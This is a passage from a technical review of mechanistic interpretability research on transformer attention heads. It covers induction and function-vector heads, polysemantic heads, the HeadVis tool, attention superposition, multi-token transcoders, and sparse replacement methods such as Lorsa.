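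### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Copy suppression united several labels under one role. Researchers studying in-context learning may have made the opposite mistake, crediting one kind of head with the effects of another. Crosbie and Shutova reported in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that ablating even a few induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, to near chance. On language tasks, the ablation removed most of the benefit of having examples in the prompt.

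Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute most in-context learning to function-vector heads instead. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

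In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by only 5% to 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing one kind of head could therefore also remove some of the behaviour associated with the other.

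Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

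Whether a model needs a particular head for in-context learning depends on how in-context learning is measured, so any claim that it does should state the measure. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

The control shows that larger models can largely do without heads that score highly only on induction. The models may still need induction itself, because the control left in place heads that perform induction and also have another role. Yin and Steinhardt did not test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, so repeating their control on those two models would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova.

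A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed the training of seven models and found that many eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex behaviour. They also consider that these heads may have kept doing induction and added other behaviours, so that induction made up a smaller part of their attention. They find this explanation harder to reconcile with the harm done by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores.

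### Polysemantic heads

A head that carries out several unrelated behaviours is called polysemantic. To estimate how common such heads are in GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the combined outputs of all the heads in each layer and split each feature's direction into one piece per head. A piece's relative length indicates how much its head contributes to the feature. They examined the ten features each head contributed to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

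The true figure could be higher or lower. Some of the 14 may be polysemantic too, because ten related features don't prove that a head has only one role. A reader may also miss what ten features have in common and count a head with one role as polysemantic. The count also depends on how broadly the reader describes a role. The words that head 10.7 suppresses have little in common, but "suppresses whatever the model is about to repeat" covers most of them.

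Xu used fixed attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token, to estimate that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work. A related count of only induction-like attention ranged from 4.7% to 27.3% across the three largest models, so the 17% to 19% range probably doesn't hold for models in general.

Heads can be polysemantic in a way that neurons can't. Because a neuron writes along a single direction, later layers need other neurons' outputs to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues point out that a head, which writes along many directions, can write the results of unrelated behaviours along different ones, so later layers can distinguish them without using any other head's output.

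### Three heads in HeadVis

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine a head across a large body of text. A user picks a head from a scatter plot, whose axes can show measures such as the head's layer or its induction score, and reads the passages where the head attends most strongly. The user can then run QK and OV attributions on any pair of tokens. HeadVis also applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. If the points form separate clusters, the head may have separate behaviours. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool is available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. The three heads discussed here come from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

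The fuzzy induction head matches "gleam" with "dream". HeadVis calculates its induction score on ordinary text but counts only exact repeats of a token, so the score misses the rhyme. Elsewhere, the head performs literal induction. Both behaviors fit the description that the head finds an earlier point in the text that resembles the current one and copies what came next. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match translations, antonyms, items in the same position in two lists, or relatives such as aunts and uncles. For the fuzzy induction head, looking at more text led to a broader description of the role, not a second role. But the broader description predicts less unless it specifies which resemblances count for which head.

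The line width head attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track the line's length. It also connects the two halves of years and the fragments of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters under PCA for queries, keys and outputs, and Luger and colleagues found few examples that fit none of them.

Luger and colleagues use PCA to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Behaviours could separate in the plot along directions that have no effect on the attention score, or look mixed there but separate along directions the plot leaves out. A more direct test would be to find weights for three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output. They propose this test but have not carried it out.

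Even the behaviour on years is hard to describe fully, because of the cutoff after 1986. On the prompt that Luger and colleagues used, a description covering every year from 1000 to 1999 holds for 987 of those 1,000 years. But the 13 exceptions are recent years, which probably appear in web text far more often than most years in the 1100s, so the description may be wrong for a much larger share of the year mentions in the model's input.

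The answer selection head got its name from multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it attends most strongly contains one. PCA shows a continuous cloud with no clusters. Luger and colleagues therefore ran attributions on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit copied content from the attended token in all three cases, but the QK circuit's features were completely different in each. The query feature for answering a multiple-choice question never activates together with the key feature for sentiment.

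Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one role, attending to whatever the model has already marked as relevant to what it is about to produce, although the head's features might suggest many roles. They support this by projecting the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looking for other features that land nearby. The closest ones also mark content as relevant, in contexts other than multiple choice, even though they point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. The query side gives a similar result. By contrast, when they start from a year feature in the line width head, the closest features are all about years.

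This suggests that the answer selection head treats different marks of relevance as equivalent. The evidence depends on the neighbouring features sharing a theme, because some unrelated features will end up close together whenever a projection maps millions of them into a much smaller space. "Relevant" is also broad enough to fit many features. Luger and colleagues looked at only a handful of examples and say they aren't fully convinced.

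### Are induction heads mainly induction heads?

When a head does something unexpected, researchers can either revise its description or conclude that it has another role. On one view, most induction heads mainly do induction, and surprises are reasons to revise the description. Kissane and colleagues found such a surprise in GPT-2 Small, where head 5.5 performs induction after a match of one token, but head 5.1 mostly does so only after a match of at least two. They took real examples with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only a single token still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The experiment shows that the old description of head 5.1 was imprecise, but it doesn't show that the head has a second, unrelated role.

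The support for this view is mostly informal and comes from reading many random examples and seeing induction in most of them. A head with a few minor roles could still be useful to study as an induction head, since its other behaviours would interfere only slightly with an analysis of induction.

*some common confusion about induction heads*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens is weak evidence of how it behaves in general. It also warns against assuming that a head in layer 28 of a model with 10 billion parameters uses the mechanism found in tiny models just because it passes the same test.

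The induction score in HeadVis avoids the problem with random tokens, but it doesn't resolve the dispute. It measures what a head does when induction is possible, not how much of the head's activity is induction. The method that McDougall and colleagues used for copy suppression could measure this. Researchers would remove all the attention that doesn't fit induction and see how much of the head's effect on ordinary text remains. If 80% remained, it would be fair to call the head mainly an induction head, whereas 20% would mean that induction is a minor part of what it does.

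### Predicting attention on unseen text

The best evidence for a role would be a description that predicts where the head attends in text nobody has examined. Luger and colleagues say that with such a description of the answer selection head, they or another model could check every example in their dataset and notice the ones that don't fit.

Researchers would have to fix the description before seeing the test passages, and choose those passages at random instead of taking the ones where the head is most active. They would also have to count both false alarms and misses. Kissane and colleagues did something similar for a single feature, which activates when induction predicts "board" as the next token. Its stronger activations almost always fitted the description. In a million tokens, they found 68 cases that fitted the pattern but didn't activate the feature. They checked all 68 by hand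 and judged "board" a poor prediction, often because induction predicted another token more strongly.

A description of a head would also have to do better than a trivial guess. In several of the models Xu tested, at least 70% of heads were classed as attending mainly to the first token of the text. For such a head, "attends to the first token" could be right most of the time and still miss everything of interest. Success on specially written sentences isn't enough either. Luger and colleagues could predict a comparison that another head makes between countries and cities 98% of the time on sentences they had constructed, but the head's behaviour on ordinary text was much less clear.

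By this standard, the description of head 10.7 works well for predicting which words the head will suppress, but not how strongly it will attend to them. The description of the answer selection head is harder to test because it depends on what the model has marked as relevant, which a reader can't see in the text. Researchers could use an SAE to find which marks are active in a new passage and then predict where the head will attend. But a wrong prediction could mean either that the description is wrong or that the SAE missed a mark.

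## Computations spread across several heads

Describing heads one at a time only works if each head does something that makes sense by itself. A model could divide one computation among several heads that also do other work. Each head would then be hard to interpret alone, even if the group were doing something simple. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal research notes, raised this possibility and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading. The notes call the single-purpose unit that a model would spread over its heads an "attentional feature", and some papers call it an attention unit.

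### What counts as attention superposition

In attention superposition, a layer implements more attentional features than it has heads by spreading some features across several heads. In the smallest case, two heads implement three features. Each head implements one feature by itself, and the two split the third between them.

Authors differ on how strictly to use the term "attention superposition". He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, look for features that span several heads and for heads that contain several features. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the term only for layers that perform more computations than they have heads. A model can also spread a computation over several heads when it has more heads than it needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found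 previous-token attention spread over most heads in one layer of a small model, and they don't apply the term to it.

A polysemantic head has several behaviours, but it may carry out each of them on its own. Redundant heads each do the whole of the same computation, so the model could lose one and keep the behaviour. In a cooperating group, such as the heads that determine when Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line, each head does a part of the computation that a reader can understand separately. When a feature is in superposition, no head does the whole computation, and a reader may be unable to identify any one head's part because parts of other features overlap with it.

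If ablating either of two heads changes little but ablating both destroys the behaviour, the heads are probably redundant. If ablating either one weakens the behaviour, they may be cooperating or sharing a feature in superposition. To tell which, researchers have to examine what each head contributes.

### How a head can be polysemantic on its own

Luger and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron is in superposition by definition, because which of its meanings applies can only be determined from other neurons. Polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition in attention heads, because a single head can write the outputs for unrelated behaviours along different directions.

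Suppose a head writes 2u for one behaviour and 2v for an unrelated one, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A later component can distinguish the behaviours from this head alone, because the dot product of the head's output with u is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A head of dimension 128 has room for many such directions. A polysemantic head may or may not be in superposition, and Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line width head in Haiku is.

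The contrast with neurons has exceptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases like "many of". No other neuron helped to distinguish these, but the model could do so by combining the neuron with the rest of the residual stream. In a second model, where the researchers discarded the rest of the stream, one neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". The model's prediction depended on how strongly the neuron fired. Unusual training forced the neurons in both models to fire rarely, so these cases don't overturn the general rule.

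The argument weakens two of the three points that He et al. list as evidence for attention superposition. One is that some heads are polysemantic, such as successor heads that also handle acronyms and copying. The other is that most heads have no clear interpretation. A head could fit either description without sharing any computation with another head.

Features from SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers often receive contributions from several heads. He and colleagues report that about 25% of their learned attention units span several heads, though a breakdown in their appendix puts the share at about half. The heads that share a unit may still be interpretable separately. For example, one unit in the small model Pythia-160M performs induction specifically for the word "you", and it is split almost equally between two induction heads.

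### Toy models with too few heads

Anthropic first tried to produce attention superposition with skip-trigrams. In a skip-trigram, written [A] … [B] → [C], C is more likely to come next if A appeared earlier and B is the current token. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. They chose skip-trigrams with the same first token, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5.

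One head can't learn both of these patterns cleanly because its OV circuit has no access to the query token. For the same reason, a head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay". When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the trained models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic interpreted this as superposition.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) cast doubt on that interpretation. The researchers had found an exact solution that handles a large number of these patterns with just two heads:

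1. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of whatever would complete the pattern. At token 1 it promotes 4, and at token 2 it promotes 5.
2. The second head attends to 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

At token 1, the first head can add 3 to the logit of 4, and the second can subtract 3 if no 0 appeared earlier. The total is then 3 when a 0 appeared and 3 − 3 = 0 when it didn't, so the pair works as an if-statement. In trained models, each head instead handles a subset of the patterns. Because two heads are enough for any number of patterns, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. Dividing patterns between heads is therefore weak evidence that a model has more computations than heads.

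The January 2024 toy model builds in the shortage. The researchers generate five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern A_i and its own fixed OV matrix W_i. The correct output comes from applying all five to a stream of random numbers and then setting negative values to zero. The model being trained has only two heads. It receives the five patterns and learns a table of mixing weights M, with one row for each head and one column for each feature. It uses the same weights to combine the patterns and the OV matrices:

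   A'_h = Σ_i M_hi A_i,  W'_h = Σ_i M_hi W_i

If m_i is the column of two numbers for feature i, multiplying out gives the output at position q, before negative values become zero:

   Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) Σ_k A_i(q, k) W_j x_k

The terms with i = j are the five computations the model is supposed to perform. The other terms are interference, in which one feature's attention pattern moves information through another feature's OV matrix. The model could avoid interference only if all five columns were perpendicular, but a plane has at most two perpendicular directions. For example, two columns of length one that are 72 degrees apart have a dot product of about 0.31. Whenever the first feature's pattern attends to a position, the model also writes about 31% of what the second feature would have written from that position.

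When the researchers plotted the five columns as points in a plane, the arrangement strongly resembled the geometry in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier Anthropic paper on features in small networks. The researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV matrices were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. Based on the formula, this may be because a sparse W_j writes to few of the output's coordinates, so interference does little damage, whereas a dense one would corrupt nearly all of them.

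Luger and colleagues, whose own team produced this model, say it isn't clear that such models capture anything that happens in real heads. The experimenters supply five correct attention patterns, and the model only has to mix them. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys, and softmax gives it a single set of positive weights at each query position. The experimenters also built in the five features, so the experiment shows what a model could do with such features but not whether language models contain them.

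*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) partly answers the first objection, because its models learn ordinary softmax attention. They solve regression tasks using examples in the prompt, and each task normally takes a pair of heads. With two tasks and four heads, each task gets its own pair. With three heads, all three contribute to both tasks, which lets the model approximate the four-head solution. Heads can therefore be scarce even when they outnumber the tasks, because each task can need more than one. The result shows that trained attention can spread computations across heads when heads are scarce, but it concerns regression on numbers, not language.

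### Multi-token transcoders

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported attempts to detect attention superposition in a real language model. They first trained a layer with many more heads to imitate an existing attention layer, while penalising complicated heads. Some of the new heads learned specific skip-trigrams or seemed to perform induction, but the results were messy and the training was hard to improve. They then switched to a simpler design, the multi-token transcoder (MTC), which reuses the original layer's attention patterns instead of learning new ones.

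An MTC reads the residual stream at the input to one layer, across the whole text. It has three parts:

1. An encoder works on each source position separately, as in an SAE, and gives feature f an activation a_f(k) at position k.
2. Each feature has a head-loading vector, with one number ℓ_fh for each head in the layer. The MTC uses these numbers to mix the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature, and then moves the activations to their destinations:

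   A_f(q, k) = Σ_h ℓ_fh A_h(q, k),  z_f(q) = Σ_k A_f(q, k) a_f(k)

3. A decoder gives each feature a direction d_f and writes Σ_f z_f(q) d_f at the destination.

Training adjusts all three parts so that the result matches either the output of the attention layer or the residual stream after the whole layer, with a penalty that keeps most activations at zero. If the target includes the MLP layer, the mixture can also contain a pattern that leaves each activation where it is. An MTC feature's head-loading vector is the same on every text, whereas the head loadings in an attribution graph are specific to one prompt.

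Mixing heads can produce a cleaner attention pattern than any single head has. Suppose head 1 gives a weight of 0.6 to a relevant word and 0.4 to an irrelevant one. Head 2 gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.4, and the rest of its attention goes to a position where the feature is inactive. With loadings of 1 and −1, the mixed pattern has a weight of 0.5 on the relevant word and 0 on the irrelevant one. If the feature's activation on the relevant word is 4, the destination receives an activation of 2. Examining each head separately would still show both attending to the irrelevant word.

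Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated. Its output was positive until the sentiment flipped, and negative afterwards. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which is possible only because the loadings can be negative. The team didn't know what these features were for, but suggested that they might detect changes from one token to the next.

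The induction features relied mainly on heads the team had already identified as induction heads. This is a useful check on the method, which could have matched the layer's output using a mixture unrelated to those heads. It also suggests that some behaviours stay within a few recognisable heads.

### Tying each feature to one head

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second set of MTCs in which each feature could use only the head on which it had the largest loading. At equal reconstruction error, L0, the average number of features active at once, was usually two to four times as high in the restricted MTCs as in the unrestricted ones.

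The restricted features also attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated or that didn't fit the pattern in the feature's other examples. This would make sense if each head's pattern contained parts of several features and only a mixture of heads could isolate one of them. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a moderate update towards attention superposition.

The unrestricted version should never do worse if training goes well, because it can copy the restricted one by setting all but one of each feature's loadings to zero. The evidence for superposition is therefore the size of the gap between the two versions, but a large gap could also arise without superposition in the strict sense. Suppose two heads both carry the information that a passage is in French, one from the start of the passage and the other from the last few words. A single unrestricted feature can cover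 both heads, while the restricted version needs one feature for each. The number of active features would double even though both heads are easy to understand and the layer has more heads than it needs.

Computations may not outnumber heads even when features do, because each MTC feature writes along one direction, and a behaviour such as induction, which can copy many kinds of content, takes up many features. Jermyn and colleagues often saw several induction features with nearly identical head loadings. They tried grouping features with similar loadings, using many different numbers of groups, and found a smooth range of group sizes with no natural cutoff. The result is therefore stronger evidence that computations are spread over heads than that the layer has too few heads for them.

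### One dictionary for two layers

A computation might also be spread over heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues looked for this in the value vectors, which each head computes at a source position before its attention pattern determines where they go. They trained one SAE on the joined value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads.

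The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined to reach the same normalised error. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The team considered this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. They also found some support in SAEs trained on attention outputs, where those covering several layers gave somewhat better reconstructions and simpler attribution graphs.

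One would expect the count to halve if most features were present in both layers. If the same 40 features are active in each layer, separate SAEs have 80 active features in total and a joint SAE has 40. But the residual stream could produce this overlap without any shared attention computation. What earlier layers write to the stream usually stays there, so heads in layers 4 and 10 can both read, for example, that a token is a surname and then use it for unrelated purposes. The SAE's input is only the values, which don't include where either layer attends or what its heads write.

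One control would be to train a single SAE on the residual stream at the same two layers. If it also needed half as many features as two separate SAEs, the saving would probably come from information that persists in the stream. A second control would be to pair layer 4 with a layer that has no clear induction heads. If the saving were just as large, shared induction would be an unlikely explanation.

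The comparison may also favour the joint SAE because of how the team combined the errors. They added the normalised errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by √2. If normalised error means the usual fraction of variance left unexplained, two SAEs with errors of 0.2 each would get a combined error of about 0.28, although together they leave only 20% of the variance unexplained. A different normalisation could justify the √2.

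### What a confirmed example would look like

*HeadVis* (May 2026), which shares three authors with the April 2025 notes (Jermyn, Luger and Batson), says that the team has "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This is compatible with the earlier claim of significant evidence, because that evidence is averaged over many features. Dictionaries that can combine heads describe attention layers more compactly than dictionaries that can't, which suggests that the model combines heads too. But a compact description can also exploit regularities that the model doesn't use. To confirm an example, researchers would need to identify a particular computation, the heads that share it, and how later layers use the result.

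Luger and colleagues would like to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads attending between the same tokens. The line-breaking heads don't qualify because each can be interpreted separately, even though their joint behaviour is complex.

They would also like to see an attention version of a feature for Hebrew that researchers found in MLP neurons. Each head would look interpretable where it is most active, but the shared feature would be hidden in the weak activations of many heads, so anyone who read only the passages with the strongest attention would miss it.

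Researchers could start with MTC features that have loadings on several heads, perhaps the feature for surprising items. They could write down what the feature is supposed to do and test whether the mixed pattern fits that description on new text when no single head's pattern does. They would then need to remove the feature's contribution from all the heads that share it, leaving the rest of those heads' output intact, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If removing the contribution from one head made no difference, that head's share might be redundant.

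This would show that the computation is spread over several heads. To establish superposition in the strict sense that Bushnaq and colleagues prefer, researchers would also have to find the other computations in the same heads and show that there are more of them than the heads could carry separately. Luger and colleagues would then want a toy model that reproduces the example, so that its design could be based on something observed in a language model.

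## Units smaller than a head

If the head is the wrong unit for describing attention, a better unit would have to meet three requirements. Each unit should have a single purpose, so that one description covers everything it does. Only a few units should be active at any position, because an explanation with thousands of parts is too hard to follow. The units should also be faithful to the layer, meaning that together they reproduce its output, ideally by the same steps.

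These requirements conflict. Treating the whole layer as one unit would be perfectly faithful, but that unit would serve all of the layer's purposes. A separate unit for each training text would be easy to describe but useless on a new text. Attention adds a difficulty that MLP layers don't have, because its units must account for where information comes from as well as what it is.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

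One approach is to leave the heads alone and look for units in what they produce. The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues read the combined outputs of a layer's heads just before W_O maps them back to the residual stream. Leaving out biases and the feature's threshold, the activation of feature f at position q is

   Σ_h Σ_k A_h(q, k) (w_fh · v_h(k))

Here v_h(k) is the value vector of head h at position k, and w_fh is the part of the feature's encoder that applies to head h. Each term is one head's contribution to the feature from one position.

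To measure faithfulness, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's real output with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the model's loss with that of the intact model and that of the model with the layer's output set to zero. For example, if the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with the output zeroed and 3.1 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 80% of the loss. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the SAEs recovered between 76% and 99% with an average of only 3 to 21 active features per token, and the researchers could interpret about 80% of the features they sampled. Results were weaker for one layer of Gemma-2B, a larger model, where the SAE needed 90 active features to recover 75% and the researchers could interpret 66% of the sample. They sampled only 30 features per layer, so the interpretability percentages are rough.

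Three families of features appeared in all the models. Induction features predict a particular next token, local context features track things like whether a token is inside a question, and high-level context features track the topic of a text, such as pets. These features are easier to describe than most heads.

The features can't explain why a head attends to one position and not another. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5, and 4.5 of it comes from one earlier word through one head, which gives that word an attention weight of 0.9. The formula identifies the word and the head, but it doesn't explain why the weight is 0.9. An SAE on attention outputs is trained on the result after softmax has set the weights, so a larger one wouldn't help. Jermyn and colleagues list two further drawbacks. The heads behind a given feature can vary from prompt to prompt, and a researcher can see where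 the feature is active at the destination but not at the source. They generally prefer multi-token transcoders, which show both ends, although these also use the original layer's attention patterns.

### The attention replacement layer

Before trying multi-token transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues tried a wide replacement layer in which each head had its own QK and OV circuits. Ideally, each head would do only one thing, and its circuits would show both where information comes from and what information moves.

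The main design problem was how to stop the training process from packing several behaviours into one new head. Jermyn and colleagues added a penalty based on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the strengths with which it acts along its independent directions). For each head, the penalty is

   (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where the bars stand for the nuclear norm. Calculating this norm directly is expensive, but penalising the squared entries of W_Q and W_K has the same minimum, so the team could use that as a cheap substitute.

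A small example shows why β has to lie in this range. Take four unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which needs one direction of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. Compare them with an induction behaviour that uses four directions to find the right position and four to copy what is there. With β = 0.75, the penalties are:

| | In one head | In four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four skip-trigrams | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 × (1 × 1)^0.75 = 4 |
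| One induction behaviour | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 | 4 × (4 × 1)^0.75 ≈ 11.3 |

Splitting up the skip-trigrams lowers the penalty, but splitting induction across the four heads raises it, because each head would need its own copy of the matching circuit. The first effect would disappear if β were ½, and the second if β were 1.

Jermyn and colleagues think the most likely reason for their messy results is poor optimisation, not a flaw in this theory. The layer was unlike anything they had trained before, and it was hard to scale efficiently to large numbers of heads. They also had several possible loss functions, each with its own settings, and no clear measure for choosing between them. They still believe the approach can probably work, though not easily. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether attention has simple units of this kind.

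### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues also replace the layer, but they fix the size of each unit's OV circuit in advance instead of using a penalty to shrink it. Their method is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. A Lorsa unit u works as follows:

1. It computes queries, keys and an attention pattern A_u in the same way as an ordinary head.
2. It reads a single number from each source position, using one vector w_v in place of the matrix W_V, and averages these numbers with the weights from the pattern. This gives the unit's activation:

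   z_u(q) = Σ_k A_u(q, k) (w_v · x_k)

3. At each position, the layer keeps only the K units with the largest activations. Each of these writes its activation times a fixed direction w_o to the residual stream.

Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, Lorsa has about 6,000 units per layer and keeps 64 of them at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads per layer, Lorsa has about 32,000 units per layer and keeps 128.

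He and colleagues wanted the queries and keys to be one-dimensional too, but the fit became much worse when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. If every unit had its own full-sized query and key weights, a single Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M would need about 600 million parameters, several times as many as the whole model. Groups of 64 units therefore share one set of these weights, which reduces the layer to about 18 million parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the groups contain 128 units.

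Because of this sharing, the 6,000 units in a Pythia layer have only 96 different attention patterns at any position, though that is still eight times as many as the original heads have. He et al. acknowledge that a sharing group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity rule applied to each dimension of its output. The units in a group often do related but distinct things, though in some groups they have no clear relation.

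To check whether Lorsa merely copies the original QK circuits, He and colleagues trained one version with the original query and key weights held fixed. It left 12.4% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned these weights from scratch. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about where to attend that the original weights don't contain. The gain is small, and it is unclear whether it helps explain the original layer. An attention pattern that fits the output better than the original one may show a shared computation more clearly, or it may just produce the same output in a different way.

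Lorsa units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each unit from the passages where it was most active, then use only that description to predict its activity on other passages. They compared Lorsa with SAEs of the same size in every layer of Pythia-160M, on where units were active and on which earlier tokens contributed. Lorsa did better in six of the 24 comparisons and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

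Many of the units are narrower versions of known heads, such as a successor unit, a copy suppression unit and induction units that specialise in surnames or Italian text. Other units in Llama-3.1-8B seem to keep a topic available. One is active throughout a passage about a presidency and draws on the words that established the topic, however far back they are.

### Adding 36 and 62

The prompt "36+62=" gives a good idea of what Lorsa can add to a description of whole heads. He and colleagues found six units in layers 15 and 16 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry the two operands to the final position. They tested each unit on all sums of two numbers below 100 to see which operands activated it:

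| Operand | Units active when the operand |
|---|---|
| 36 | is between 27 and 43; ends in 4, 5 or 6; ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | ends in 2; is between 38 and 63; is between 55 and 99 |

No unit represents 36 by itself. The two lists of final digits share only 6, and 36 is the only number between 27 and 43 that ends in 6. Likewise, 62 is the only number between 55 and 63 that ends in 2. An attention pattern would show that a head attends from "=" to "36", but not that the information arrives as three partial descriptions. The model still has to add the operands that these units deliver.

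Even units smaller than a head have less tidy roles than the table suggests. With other operators, the unit for a second operand ending in 2 responds to different conditions. In subtraction it responds when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. On ordinary text, it attends to numbers that end in 2. A reader could count this as one role (something like "a 2 that matters here") or as several, and the same difficulty arises with whole heads.

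He and colleagues give two figures for the share of units spread over several heads, 25% and about half, which may reflect different cutoffs. The larger one comes from counting how many original heads are needed to account for at least 90% of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About a quarter of the units need two heads and another quarter need three or more, so the 25% figure would be right only if "several" means at least three.

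### Inactive units and shared error

Most units in Lorsa are almost never active, and He and colleagues found the same with SAEs on attention outputs. They suspected that attention outputs have a different structure from MLP outputs and the residual stream, where SAEs of the same size have few inactive features with the right settings.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a later study by members of the same team, supports this. They measured how evenly each kind of activation fills the available dimensions, using the effective rank, which is highest when the singular values of a set of activations are all equal. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, but if one makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions,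 compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions of the attention output were enough to recover over 99% of the loss, whereas the MLP output needed 95%.

SAE features normally start training in random directions, so many start in directions that attention outputs hardly use and never become active. Wang and colleagues projected the starting directions onto the part of the space that the outputs do use. This and a change of optimiser reduced the share of inactive features in a million-feature SAE from 87% to below 1%. They report that the projection also reduces inactive units in replacement layers such as Lorsa. Most inactive features therefore seem to result from how training starts, so they aren't evidence that attention has fewer behaviours than researchers expected.

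The output that these units fail to capture may be a more serious problem. He and colleagues compared the errors of Lorsa and SAEs and found that both methods tend to do badly in the same layers and on the same tokens, with errors that point in related directions. Because the two methods compute their activations differently, this suggests that both miss the same things, which could be very rare features or parts of the output that aren't sparse. If part of attention's output isn't sparse, no method can reproduce it with only a few active units.

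Lorsa has nonetheless become a practical tool. Its units are the attention nodes in the OpenMOSS team's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. These graphs combine Lorsa with transcoders in what Neuronpedia calls complete replacement models. The label on Neuronpedia for these Lorsa layers indicates about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time.

### Taking the weights apart

Instead of building a substitute, Bushnaq and colleagues break up the model's own weights. The group, led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, published its method in April 2026 under the name adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

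   W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, and the number of pieces can exceed the number of rows or columns. VPD looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces on each token.

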